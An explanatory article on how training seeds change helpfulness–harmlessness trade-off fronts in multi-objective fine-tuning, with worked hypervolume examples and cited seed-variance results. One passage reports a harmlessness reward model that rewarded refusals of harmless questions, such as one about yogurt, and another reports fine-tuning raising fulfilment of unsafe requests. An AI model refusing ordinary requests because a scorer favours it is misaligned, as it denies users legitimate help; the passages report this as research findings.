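# How consistent are language-model trade-off fronts across training seeds?

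## What is a trade-off front, and what does a random seed change in it?

Developers who fine-tune a language model to be both helpful and harmless usually reach a point where they can raise one score only by lowering the other. So they produce several models that balance the two differently and plot each one by its scores. The trade-off front, also called a Pareto front, consists of the models for which no other model in the set scores at least as high on both qualities and higher on at least one. Researchers use these fronts to judge training methods, but a front from one round of training is only one sample of a method's results. Repeating the same training with a different random seed produces models with different scores, which changes the positions of the points on the front.

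### Fine-tuning on a reward

Pre-training leaves a language model able to continue text, and supervised fine-tuning on example answers gets it to respond to requests. Fine-tuning on a reward comes after that. It needs a number for how good an answer is, and since nobody can write down a formula for helpfulness, developers usually train a second network, the reward model, to supply one. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-for-All*, set out the standard recipe. Labellers compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The recipe assumes that they prefer answer y₁ to answer y₂ on prompt x with probability

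σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

where r is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Developers fit r to the labellers' choices. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm (most often PPO, short for proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the model parameters, the numbers inside the network, so that high-scoring answers become likelier.

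An objective is any quantity on which developers score the fine-tuned model, with higher scores counting as better. The quantity can be crude, and a front "for harmlessness" is a front for one particular harmlessness scorer. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, trained models against one harmlessness reward model and found that it gave high scores to refusals of harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. A second harmlessness scorer, which they had kept out of training, gave the same refusals low scores.

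### Conflict and dominance

Thorough answers score well on helpfulness and cautious ones on harmlessness, but for some prompts a model can't fully satisfy both goals. Lee and colleagues asked a model which animals one can hunt for fun. It listed deer, ducks, geese and several more when the balance was set fully toward helpfulness, and refused when it was set fully toward harmlessness. At the midpoint, it gave a list and added advice about local laws and licences.

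They also measured the conflict directly, by taking answers from a model that had not been optimised for either objective and counting how often the two reward models ranked a pair of answers in the same order. Two unrelated scorers would agree half the time. The helpfulness and harmlessness scorers agreed on about 26% of pairs on both of the study's dialogue datasets, so the answer that one scored higher was usually the one that the other scored lower. On a summarisation task, where one scorer judged a summary's quality and the other its faithfulness to the source, agreement was about 44%, close to chance, which left little to trade off. When they substituted a different quality scorer, their own method's front shrank to a single point, and even a separate training run for each balance of the two objectives spread the models only slightly.

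A model is on the trade-off front if no other model dominates it. Model A dominates model B if A scores at least as high on every objective and strictly higher on at least one. Suppose three models have (helpfulness, harmlessness) scores of (0.2, 0.8), (0.5, 0.6) and (0.8, 0.3). All three are on the front, because the more helpful models score lower on harmlessness. A fourth model at (0.4, 0.6) would not be on the front, because the model at (0.5, 0.6) scores the same on harmlessness and higher on helpfulness.

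This definition is relative to a set of models, and the set is always limited. In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) point out that the true front is unknown in real applications, because a better starting model, algorithm or dataset could always push it outward. They therefore define the front relative to a training procedure. Zhou and colleagues use the term "empirical front" for the models that a procedure produces. Every published plot of a front shows an empirical front, and each training seed produces its own.

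### Preference weights and the weighted sum

Most methods steer a model to one place on the front with preference weights: non-negative numbers, one per objective, that sum to one. With M objectives, preference weights w₁ to w_M and reward models r₁ to r_M, training looks for the model π that maximises

E[ w₁·r₁(x, y) + … + w_M·r_M(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the average weighted reward over prompts x and the answers y that π writes. The second is a penalty for differing from the starting model π₀. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here the average of log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) over π's own answers. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they become more different. β sets the strength of the penalty. Zhou and colleagues note that without the penalty, answers lose variety and the model over-optimises the reward until quality degrades.

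If π could be any distribution over answers, the best one would have a closed form: the starting model's probability for each answer, multiplied by exp( (w₁·r₁ + … + w_M·r_M) / β ) and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. The seed does not appear in this formula, so there is exactly one optimum for a given starting model, reward models, preference weights and β. Results vary between seeds because a real network, trained for a limited number of steps on a sample of prompts, stops short of that optimum at a point that depends on chance.

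Preference weights control a model's behaviour less precisely than they appear to. They multiply raw rewards, so an objective whose scorer produces large numbers counts for more than its weight suggests. Many teams therefore rescale the rewards first. Even then, evenly spaced weights need not give evenly spaced behaviour. In *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026) asked models with different preference weights whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun. The answer at (0.5, 0.5) was almost the same as the answer at (0, 1), apart from a few garbled tokens, while the model at (0.7016, 0.2984) gave a different judgement from either extreme.

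There are also undominated models that a weighted sum can never find, because it reaches only the parts of a front that bulge outward. Suppose the middle model in the invented example had scored (0.4, 0.4) instead of (0.5, 0.6). It would still be undominated, but for every choice of preference weights, its weighted sum would be 0.4 and at least one of the outer two models would have a higher one.

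### Four ways to produce a front

Scalarised training applies the formula directly: the developer fixes the preference weights, trains a model, and starts again for the next choice. The version with reinforcement learning goes by the name multi-objective RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback). It is expensive. Lee and colleagues needed eleven runs and about 102 GPU hours to cover eleven preference weightings with a seven-billion-parameter model. Zhou and colleagues replace the reinforcement learning with a preference loss, in a method they call MODPO (multi-objective direct preference optimisation). It exploits the closed form above, which ties the weighted reward of an answer to the model's own probability for it, so that one can train the language model straight from labellers' choices. The developer picks one objective k that has comparison data, trains ordinary reward models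 for the rest, and then, over pairs in which labellers preferred y⁺ to y⁻, minimises

−log σ( (1/w_k) · [ β·ℓ(y⁺) − β·ℓ(y⁻) − m ] )

with ℓ(y) = log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ). The margin m is the weighted lead of y⁺ over y⁻ on the other objectives. Where the preferred answer also wins on those, the model has to separate the two answers by more; where it loses on them, by less. In theory the loss has the same optimum as the weighted-sum formula, and Zhou and colleagues report a third of the computing cost. But each choice of preference weights still takes its own run.

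Parameter interpolation needs only one training run per objective. In rewarded soups, all runs start from the same pre-trained model, and each maximises a single reward. The developer then averages the resulting parameters, θ = λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ with λ₁ + λ₂ = 1, and varies λ₁ from 0 to 1 to trace a front without further training. This works when the averaged model scores at least as well on each objective as the same weighted average of the two models' scores. Rame and colleagues, who introduced the method, found that this held across their tasks. They attribute it to the shared starting point, which keeps the runs close together; it does not hold for networks trained from scratch. A variant called Bone Soups trains its models on skewed mixtures of the rewards rather than on single rewards, then averages their parameters.

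A third family of methods trains one model that takes the preference weights as input. Lee and colleagues write them into the prompt, in the form "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and draw new preference weights for each prompt during training so that the model learns to follow them. Other designs put target reward values in the prompt or build the preference weights into the network's layers. The developer has to choose how often to draw from each region of preference weights, and this choice affects the front. In the same study, draws concentrated near equal preference weights worked well for harmlessness against helpfulness but collapsed the front for humour against helpfulness. Their method, MAESTRO, shifts the draws during training toward the preference weights on which the model currently performs worst. One run took about 9 GPU hours.

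Mixing at decoding time combines the trained models' outputs without changing the models. In *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) start with one model per objective and choose each next token from a linear combination of all the models' predictions, weighted by preference. They derive this rule from the closed-form optimum and report a 12.8% higher overall reward than a parameter-merging baseline when three objectives count equally. The drawback is that every model has to run for every token. Later work also operates on model outputs, and *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) describes such methods as modifying the model's output logits, the raw scores that become token probabilities.

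These families differ in how many training runs produce one front, and so in how random variation in a single run affects the points along it.

### What a seed changes, and what it does not

Training programs take their random choices from a deterministic generator, which returns the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. Changing the seed changes the sequence but not the data, the settings or the preference weights. According to *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), the seed affects a fine-tuned model mainly through the order of the training batches and the initial values of the parameters. Because a pre-trained model already has its parameters, the only ones that need random initial values are usually those in LoRA adapters, small added matrices that many teams train instead of the full network. In reinforcement learning, the seed also affects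 which answers the model samples and learns from.

Between-seed variation is the spread of a score, or of a whole front, over repeated training runs with the same settings. It is easy to confuse with evaluation error, the uncertainty in one finished model's score that comes from testing it on a finite set of prompts and sampled answers. One can write a measured score as

measured score = average over all seeds + deviation of this run + evaluation error

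Testing the same model on ten times as many prompts shrinks the last term but does not change the middle one. Measuring the middle term requires more training runs.

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models to reason in Greek. They spent weeks comparing training recipes and treated differences of a few points as effects of the data. Then they trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and the runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a 1,000-item test, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The usual error bar for a test of that size, which covers only the chance involved in which items are included, was ±3.4 points. If that is a conventional 95% margin, it corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, well under half of the one between seeds. All three models took the same test and answered without random sampling,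 so the gap must come from training. Three runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation reliably, and because two scores were close and one was far lower, Kirouane and Petrocheilos suspect an occasional failed run more than steady variation across seeds. The score is also a single accuracy figure, not a trade-off front. Still, the runs clearly show that variation between seeds is separate from the uncertainty due to the choice of test items.

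An error bar on a front can reflect evaluation error, variation across training seeds, or the choice of preference weights used for testing, so readers need to check which it covers. In one of their experiments, Kim and colleagues score each model on 100 prompts with four sampled answers per prompt, which leaves some evaluation error in every point. The error bars on their main results measure how much those results depend on the choice of test weights, not evaluation error or seed variation, because they average over seeds and then resample the weights. They analyze training seeds separately.

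### Three seeds, three fronts

Suppose the developer in the invented example repeats the whole procedure twice, changing only the seed. The three preference weightings and their order stay the same. The first leans toward harmlessness, the second is even, and the third leans toward helpfulness. For simplicity, suppose also that evaluation error is negligible.

| | Leaning to harmlessness | Even | Leaning to helpfulness | Hypervolume |
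|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 1 | (0.2, 0.8) | (0.5, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.3) | 0.43 |
| Seed 2 | (0.3, 0.9) | (0.6, 0.5) | (0.7, 0.2) | 0.44 |
| Seed 3 | (0.1, 0.7) | (0.4, 0.6) | (0.9, 0.4) | 0.45 |

The last column summarizes each front as one number, its hypervolume. This is the area (or volume, with three objectives) of all score combinations that the front matches or beats, measured from a fixed reference point that is worse than every model. Each model covers the rectangle between the reference point and itself, and the hypervolume is the total area covered, with overlaps counted once. *The Hypervolume Indicator* (Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete, 2020) gives the definition for objectives where lower is better. Here higher is better, so the rectangles extend in the opposite direction.

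With two objectives one can do the sum by hand. Take the reference point (0, 0) and cut the covered region into vertical strips, one per model, from left to right. Each strip runs from the previous model's helpfulness to this model's helpfulness, and its height is this model's harmlessness. For seed 1:

- from 0 to 0.2 at height 0.8: 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16
- from 0.2 to 0.5 at height 0.6: 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18
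- from 0.5 to 0.8 at height 0.3: 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09

The total is 0.43. Seed 2 gives 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.27 + 0.15 + 0.02 = 0.44, and seed 3 gives 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.07 + 0.18 + 0.20 = 0.45.

Hypervolume is popular largely because a front that dominates another as a whole always has the larger hypervolume, a property Guerreiro and colleagues call strict monotonicity. But a larger hypervolume does not guarantee that a front dominates the other. Seed 3 has the largest area in the table, yet its model at the harmless end, (0.1, 0.7), is worse on both objectives than the corresponding models from the other two seeds.

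The hypervolume also depends on the reference point. For each objective, Lee and colleagues set this point a tenth of the range below the lowest score among all the models they compare. For the nine invented models, that rule gives (0.02, 0.13), and the hypervolumes become 0.313, 0.334 and 0.322. Seed 2 now comes first, although the models are the same. Some papers instead measure the area that a front leaves uncovered, so lower is better. On this measure, Rame and colleagues report 0.367 for rewarded soups and 0.340 for scalarised training on one summarisation dataset, and 1.176 and 1.186 on another. Each method does better on one dataset, but without repeated seeds nobody can tell whether either gap is larger than the variation between seeds.

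The three fronts cross, although their areas measured from the reference point (0, 0) lie within 0.02 of each other and would by themselves suggest that the method is very consistent. Seed 2 is ahead of both others at the harmless end and behind both at the helpful end, where seed 3 leads. A user who wants the helpfulness-leaning model gets (0.7, 0.2) from one seed and (0.9, 0.4) from another, which is better by 0.2 on both objectives. The areas are similar because each front roughly regains at one end what it loses at the other. Something similar happens with ordinary test scores. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports that changing the seed alters a fine-tuned model's individual predictions as well as its overall score, so its analysis measures the consistency of the predictions separately.

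A claim that a front is stable across seeds needs to specify whether it is about the front's position, shape, or summary score. Position is where the front's points lie, and it changes a good deal in the example. Shape is how much of one objective is lost for each point gained on the other. Between the two end models, each point of helpfulness gained comes with a loss of 1.75 points of harmlessness in seed 2, about 0.83 in seed 1, and less than 0.4 in seed 3. If every model gains 0.1 on both objectives, the position changes but the shape does not. The summary score is the hypervolume or another single number used to summarize the front, and it can stay the same while position and shape change. Each kind of claim needs its own evidence. A claim about position needs a comparison that uses the fronts of all seeds, such as an attainment function, which records for every combination of scores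 the share of seeds whose front matches or beats it.

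## How does randomness in training reach the front?

Two training runs with identical settings can differ in the adapter's starting values, the order of the data, the answers sampled in reinforcement learning, the reward models that score those answers, and the rounding of sums on the hardware. Such a difference can move one point of a front or all of them, depending on how many runs produced the front and what those runs had in common.

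### Adapters, data order and sampled answers

A LoRA adapter adds the product of two small matrices, A and B, to a matrix of the original network. A usually starts with random values and B with zeros. The product is then zero, so every run begins as the same model, but the random A limits the directions in which the first updates can change it. In Kirouane and Petrocheilos's Greek reasoning runs, the seed determined only A's initial values and the order of the training data, and these two differences produced the whole spread.

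*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) compares five small language models that differed only in their initial parameters, five that differed only in data order, and five that differed in both. The standard deviations of the final loss (the prediction error on text) were 0.0076, 0.0072 and 0.0082, respectively. Varying either source alone produced roughly nine tenths of the spread from varying both, which suggests that holding one fixed removes little of the variation. If the two sources added up as independent noise, varying both would have given a standard deviation of about 0.0105. Five runs give only a loose estimate of a standard deviation, and these models were trained from scratch, so the figures may not carry over to fine-tuning.

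Some training programs accidentally hold a source of randomness fixed. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, the seed controlled the initial parameters but did not affect how the data was shuffled. All three runs therefore used the same batches in the same order, and the researchers describe the spread between runs as a lower bound on full seed variation.

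In reinforcement learning, random differences in the sampled answers can build up over a run. Kim and colleagues train with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several answers to each prompt, four in their experiments, and rewards each one by how it compares with the group's average. A mediocre answer can therefore get a positive or negative signal depending on how good the other three happen to be. Each update changes the model that samples the next answers, so an early chance difference can affect the rest of the run. In one experiment, they fine-tune the full network, so there is no adapter to initialise and the seed acts mainly through the order of the prompts and the sampled answers.

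When training has several stages, the seed may be varied in only one of them. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) ran the last of three stages with three seeds, each time starting from the same model produced by the first two. The paper notes that the resulting spread does not measure variation in the full pipeline.

### The reward model's own seed

A reward model is also a trained network, so training it with another seed would have produced a slightly different one. Experiments on fronts tend to exclude this source of variation. Rame and colleagues downloaded reward models that were already trained, and Kim and colleagues used public ones. In their experiment with full fine-tuning, Kim and colleagues also used the same constants to rescale the rewards for all preference weights, models and seeds.

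Zhou and colleagues need a reward model to compute the margin in their loss, and they train it once for all preference weights. They call the margin noiseless, which is true for a fixed reward model because it always assigns the same margin to the same pair of answers. But a reward model trained from another seed would assign different margins, and this would affect every model on the front.

In the closed-form optimum, the log-probability of an answer contains the term wⱼ·rⱼ/β, so an error δ in reward model j shifts that term by wⱼ·δ/β. With β = 0.1 and a preference weight wⱼ of 0.5, an error of 0.2 shifts it by 1, which makes the answer about 2.7 times as likely relative to an answer that the reward model scored correctly. Retraining one reward model therefore disturbs the front wherever its objective has any weight, and most strongly where it has full weight.

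If the developer also tests with the retrained reward model, the scale of that axis also changes. Zhou and colleagues reuse trained reward models to evaluate long answers to questions, and warn that this may bias the evaluation.

### Rounding differences under a fixed seed

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a sum can depend on the order of its additions. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each step rounds back down, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Graphics processors divide long sums among many parallel units and may combine the parts in a different order from one run to the next. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains that the resulting tiny differences can change which token a model picks when the leading candidates are almost equally likely. In reinforcement learning, a changed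 token can lead to a different answer, reward and update.

Mixture-of-experts models are especially sensitive to rounding differences. They contain many sub-networks, and a router sends each token to the few that score highest. According to *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025), a rounding difference can change the router's selection, turning a tiny change into a large one and making reinforcement learning less stable.

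*When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) isolated the effect of rounding by keeping the seed and the total batch size fixed and changing only how the program divided each batch into smaller pieces. The gradient would have been identical in exact arithmetic, but the runs diverged, and the models came to differ in how they reported their own failures. Such differences could also appear late in training, so two runs may agree for a long time and then diverge.

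A fixed seed therefore doesn't guarantee a repeatable model. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) cites earlier work that found significant variability between runs with the same code, settings and seed. Every comparison between seeds also includes this noise, because rounding differs between runs.

### Separate runs for each preference weighting

Scalarised training uses a separate run for each preference weighting, so randomness in training moves each point of the front separately. If one run turns out well and its neighbour badly, the front becomes jagged, with dents that don't reflect the trade-off between the objectives. If a run turns out badly enough, its model is dominated by a neighbouring one and drops off the front.

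If all nine runs in the invented example are independent, the three models in each row of the table share only a label. Choosing any one of the three models for each weighting gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 fronts, all equally valid as examples of what the method produces. All three models are undominated in every front, but the fronts' hypervolumes, measured from (0, 0), range from 0.31 to 0.55, compared with only 0.43 to 0.45 for the three rows of the table. There are 36 ways to sort the nine models into three separate fronts, and the table happens to show the one with the most similar hypervolumes. The 27 fronts reuse the same nine models, so they cannot replace 27 repetitions of the training.

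A developer can also use one seed for all the weightings. The runs then start from the same adapter and receive the prompts in the same order. If those shared choices help or hurt all the models alike, the points rise and fall together. The difference between the scores of two points A and B has variance

v_A + v_B − 2c

where v_A and v_B are the variances of the two scores and c is their covariance across seeds. A positive c makes the differences between points, and so the shape of the front, more stable from one seed to the next. It does nothing for the front's position, which varies as much as before. The 27 combinations also stop being equally valid, because mixing seeds separates models that belong together. Only the three rows remain, and in the example one would have to take the narrow range of areas more seriously: perhaps a seed that helps the harmless end really does hurt the helpful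 end.

It's doubtful that much of this link survives training. Different preference weights reward different answers, so the runs soon sample different text, and the rounding experiment shows that far smaller differences can make runs diverge. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), a paper on a competition entry, provides some related evidence. It reports training the same system on 2,000 and on 2,600 examples under each of four seeds. If sharing a seed had cancelled most of the noise, the change in score from the smaller to the larger training set would have been similar for each seed. The four changes were −0.001, +0.005, −0.001 and −0.014. A shared seed therefore did not make this comparison reliable, although the experiment varied the amount of data rather than preference weights.

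### Interpolated fronts

However many points the developer plots, an interpolated front for two objectives depends entirely on its two endpoint runs. Write the averaged model as θ_λ = (1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂, and let R be its score on either objective. If the two endpoint models are close, R is roughly linear between them. With g for the slope (gradient) of R at θ_λ,

R(θ₁) ≈ R(θ_λ) + λ · g·(θ₁ − θ₂)

R(θ₂) ≈ R(θ_λ) − (1 − λ) · g·(θ₁ − θ₂)

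Multiplying the first line by 1 − λ and the second by λ, then adding them, cancels the terms with g and leaves

R(θ_λ) ≈ (1 − λ)·R(θ₁) + λ·R(θ₂)

Rame and colleagues use the same kind of expansion to show that averaging the parameters of two close models approximates averaging their predictions. For the variation between seeds, let v₁ and v₂ be the variances of this score at the two endpoints. If the endpoint runs are independent,

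variance at λ = (1 − λ)²·v₁ + λ²·v₂

When v₁ = v₂ = v, the variance at λ = 0.5 is v/4 + v/4 = v/2, half that of either endpoint, and the standard deviation is about 29% lower. But if v₂ is nine times v₁, the variance at the midpoint is 2.5 times v₁, so the midpoint varies more than the first endpoint. The reduction also depends on the two runs being independent. If they share a seed and their scores on this objective are perfectly correlated, the variance stays at v along the whole front.

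Neighbouring points on an interpolated front vary together across seeds because they are mixtures of the same two runs. If the endpoint scores are independent and have equal variance, the scores at λ = 0.4 and λ = 0.5 have a correlation of about 0.98. An interpolated front with eleven points therefore looks smooth even when both endpoint runs had unlucky seeds, so its smoothness is not evidence that the front is consistent across seeds.

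The linear approximation fails near an optimum. There the slope is close to zero, and the curvature that the approximation leaves out becomes important. In the simplest case that Rame and colleagues analyse, each reward falls with the squared distance from its best parameter setting:

R₁(θ) = R₁(θ₁*) − η·‖θ − θ₁*‖²

Here θ₁* is the best setting for the first reward, and η sets how fast the reward falls away from it. Suppose the two endpoint runs vary slightly and equally between seeds, each around a different best setting. The first run lies where R₁ is flat, so its score on R₁ barely changes between seeds and v₁ is almost zero. The linear formula then predicts a variance of v₂/4 at the midpoint. The quadratic reward gives v₂/8, because averaging halves the variance of the parameters and the slope at the midpoint is half as steep as at the second endpoint.

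It can fail more seriously when the endpoint models are far apart, since no single slope describes the region between them. The averaged model may then score below the weighted average of the endpoints, and the endpoint variances no longer predict how much it varies. Rame and colleagues expect this problem when two rewards directly oppose each other, because training would push the parameters further apart. Longer training could do the same, but the interpolated fronts held up when they doubled the number of training steps on two tasks.

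Plotting the front gives a rough check of the linear approximation. If the approximation were exact for both objectives, the front would be a straight line between its ends. The fronts that Rame and colleagues report for language models bulge above that line, which is good for the method but means the variance formula is only approximate for them.

They also found that interpolated models sometimes beat the scalarised ones, and they speculate, without measuring it, that averaging parameters reduces variance and stabilises performance. They base this on work that averages models trained for the same objective, whereas their endpoints were trained for different ones. The quadratic reward makes the idea plausible. A run that misses its best setting by a random error e loses η·‖e‖² of reward, and the average of two independent errors has half the expected squared length. If both rewards have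 the same η and all runs scatter equally, the midpoint of two endpoint runs would lose half as much reward to random error as a separate run trained on the even weighting. Real networks may not meet these conditions.

### Conditioned models and decoding-time mixing

A model that takes the preference weights as input produces every point of its front from one set of parameters. A new seed changes those parameters, so it changes the whole front, though some points may move more than others. For example, a run that happened to draw few preference weights from one end of the range may be weak at that end.

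Decoding-time mixing can appear to have no seed variation. Kim and colleagues test the method of Shi and colleagues with the component models that Shi's team released, and they use greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. Because they neither train a model nor sample answers, repeating the experiment with another seed gives the same front, apart from rounding. They therefore leave these experiments out of their analysis of training seeds. Retraining the component models would move the entire front, much as an interpolated front moves with its endpoints.

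*The learner who does not learn* (2026), a study of language models as tutors, makes the same distinction for single scores. The released adapters can be used to reproduce every reported analysis exactly, but the researchers trained each condition once and state that they have no estimate of how much results vary between runs.

### Movement along the front and across it

Changing the training seed can move a point along the front, raising one score and lowering the other, or across it, raising or lowering both. The correlation between the two scores over the seeds indicates which kind of movement dominates, and a plot can show this correlation as an ellipse around each point.

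In the invented example, the model leaning to harmlessness scored (0.2, 0.8), (0.3, 0.9) and (0.1, 0.7). Its two scores change by the same amount in the same direction, so their correlation is +1 and all the variation is across the front. The same is true of the model leaning to helpfulness. The even weighting gave (0.5, 0.6), (0.6, 0.5) and (0.4, 0.6), with a correlation of about −0.87. Seeds 1 and 2 differ only in how they trade helpfulness against harmlessness. Seed 3 is a worse model than seed 1, with the same harmlessness and less helpfulness, which keeps the correlation from reaching −1.

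Whether a seed moves a model along the front or across it affects how much a user loses. For the two outer weightings, the weighted sum of the scores varies by 0.2 between the best and worst seeds, whatever the preference weights. For the even weighting, it varies by only 0.05, although helpfulness alone still varies by 0.2. A developer can often correct movement along the front by adjusting the preference weights, which in parameter interpolation only requires choosing a different λ, but a model that has moved across the front in the wrong direction needs another training run.

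One reason to expect considerable movement along the front is that scalarised training does little to correct it. Training maximises the weighted sum, and at the best point for given preference weights, a small step along a smooth front barely changes that sum (setting aside the penalty for differing from the starting model). Training corrects drift off the front more strongly because such drift lowers the sum at once.

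The three runs in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* fit this pattern. Their pairs of scores on held-out trivia questions were (0.692, 0.809), (0.677, 0.810) and (0.672, 0.815). The second score rose as the first fell, with a correlation of about −0.80. But three runs are weak evidence of direction, because two unrelated, normally distributed scores would show a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, in about 41% of three-run samples.

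## How much do scores and fronts move between seeds?

In the experiments below, retraining with another seed changed scores by a few tenths of a percentage point to 18 points. Most of these experiments repeated single scores rather than whole fronts. Kim and colleagues come closest to repeating a whole front, but they tracked how well a few models can serve users with different preferences across seeds, which depends more on the front's shape than on its position.

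### Safety scores after fine-tuning

Harmlessness is often one axis of a front, so the spread of a safety score between seeds gives some idea of how far a point can move along that axis. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two datasets of ordinary instructions, Dolly and Alpaca. They trained every combination with five seeds and saved the model after each of five passes through the data (epochs). They scored a model by the share of 440 unsafe requests it fulfilled, as judged by another language model, so lower is better.

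Llama on Dolly after four epochs varied the most between seeds, fulfilling between 73% and 82% of the unsafe requests. The paper gives this as an example of how randomness in training and in the sampled answers adds up at temperature 0.7, where the model often picks a token other than the most likely one. With 440 requests, a score near 78% has a standard deviation of at most 2 points from sampling alone. Five models that differed only in sampling luck would then typically span about 4.6 points, half the observed range, so training probably explains a good part of the rest. But this spread is the widest among twenty combinations of model, dataset and epoch, so it shouldn't be taken as typical.

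Fine-tuning on harmless data made the models more harmful in every case, so the study's main conclusion did not depend on the seed. In a smaller comparison, Llama's average score was higher at temperature 0.7 than at temperature 0, but the ranges over five seeds overlapped so much that a researcher who ran only one seed could have concluded the opposite.

Resampling answers from a finished model measures evaluation error, not variation between training seeds. *SHARD* (2026), which introduces a method for training models to be both safe and helpful, has an appendix on "Multi-Seed Sampling Variance". Retraining all the models was not feasible, so the researchers kept each trained adapter fixed and generated five answers to each of 50 prompts. The share of answers that beat a fixed baseline varied by a few points, and harmlessness hardly changed. The researchers write that this resampling does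 not replace retraining.

### Correctness and efficiency in code

A program can be correct but too slow, and training that penalises slow programs may push a model toward fast programs that are wrong. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained models on competitive programming problems with reinforcement learning. A program earned the reward if it passed every test whose input was shorter than some threshold. Slow programs can still handle small inputs, so the reward is loose when the threshold is low and strict when all the tests are used. They trained a separate model for each of six thresholds. The trade-off comes from making one reward stricter, whereas most of the methods described earlier change the preference weights on several rewards.

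In testing, each program was labeled as correct, a resource-limit failure (it ran out of time or memory), a correctness failure (it crashed or gave a wrong answer), or a format error. On hard problems, stricter rewards led to fewer resource-limit failures and more correctness failures, while the share of solved problems hardly changed. The six models form a front whose axes are both failure rates, so lower is better on each.

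Zheng and colleagues then retrained three of the six with three seeds each, at two model sizes, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. For the larger model, they report these percentages after 6,000 training steps, as mean ± standard deviation over seeds:

| Tests used for the reward | Solved | Resource-limit failures, hard problems | Correctness failures, hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs below 1,000 characters | 61.7 ± 0.5 | 17.3 ± 1.3 | 37.5 ± 0.7 |
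| All tests | 61.6 ± 0.2 | 8.7 ± 0.9 | 49.0 ± 3.3 |

The solved column must include easier problems, although one caption in the study labels it as hard problems only. Otherwise the first row would add up to more than 100%.

The share of solved problems varied very little between seeds at 32 billion parameters, with a standard deviation of at most 0.5 points for all three rewards. At 7 billion, the standard deviation was about 0.7 to 1.0 points, and the three rewards ranked in the same order in every seed. The two larger models in the table could not be expected to keep a consistent order, because their means differ by 0.1 points.

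The two failure rates vary more, but the trade-off between them is far larger than the variation. Moving from the loose reward to the strict one lowers resource-limit failures by 8.6 points and raises correctness failures by 11.5 points, while no standard deviation in the table exceeds 3.3 points. Some of the variation may come from sampling rather than training. The study usually tests ten programs for each of 123 hard problems. With 1,230 programs, sampling alone can produce a standard deviation of up to 0.8 points for a resource-limit failure rate of 8.7%, 1.1 points for one of 17.3%, and 1.4 points for the two correctness failure rates. Three of the four standard deviations are close to or below these limits, but the 3.3 points for correctness failures under the strict reward is more than double its limit.

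That deviation also helps show whether the seed moves a model along the front or across it. If the seed only moved a model along the front, every additional correctness failure would replace a resource-limit failure, and the two rates would vary equally. Under the strict reward, the two rates have standard deviations of 3.3 and 0.9 points, so their sum must have a standard deviation of at least 2.4 points, whatever their correlation. Some seeds therefore produced more total failures than others, which means the seed also moved models across the front.

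This experiment is close to a repeated front, but it covers only three of the six points and summarises each failure rate separately. Readers can't tell from the summaries whether a seed that did well under the loose reward also did well under the strict one, so they can't draw the three fronts and compare their shapes. Extending the experiment would also take a lot of compute, since one run of the larger model took about 11,000 GPU hours.

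### A comparison of two rewards that changed with the seed

In the code study, the effect of the reward was much larger than the variation between seeds. Mendi and Bent (2026) found the opposite in *Why2Speak*. Their assistant, built on Qwen3-8B, follows a group conversation and decides at each point whether to speak. It writes out its reasoning before it decides, and they wanted to know whether that reasoning influences the decision.

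The model was trained with two rewards. The accuracy reward is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one. The faithfulness reward is the same, except that a correct decision earns 1.3 if the model would have decided differently with its reasoning cut short.

To measure the influence of the reasoning, they cut it off halfway and counted how many decisions changed. They then replaced it with neutral filler text of the same length and counted again. The dependence gap is the second rate minus the first. Before training, the rates were 0.277 with the reasoning cut off and 0.403 with filler, which gives a gap of 0.126. A positive gap means that half of the real reasoning keeps decisions closer to the original ones than filler does, so the content matters. Training with three seeds per reward gave these gaps:

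| Reward | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.046 | −0.070 | 0.110 | 0.029 | 0.091 |
| Faithfulness | 0.080 | 0.110 | 0.063 | 0.084 | 0.024 |

The means differ by 0.056, but the three accuracy runs span 0.180 and differ in sign. Training one model per reward could have produced any of nine pairs of runs. The faithfulness reward would look better in six of them, the accuracy reward would look better in two, and the two would tie in one.

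All six gaps, including the negative one, were statistically significant when Mendi and Bent tested them over the evaluation examples. The same reward therefore had significant results in opposite directions. A test over examples accounts for evaluation error but not for variation between seeds. Mendi and Bent conclude that a comparison of rewards should base its sample size on the number of training runs, not the number of examples.

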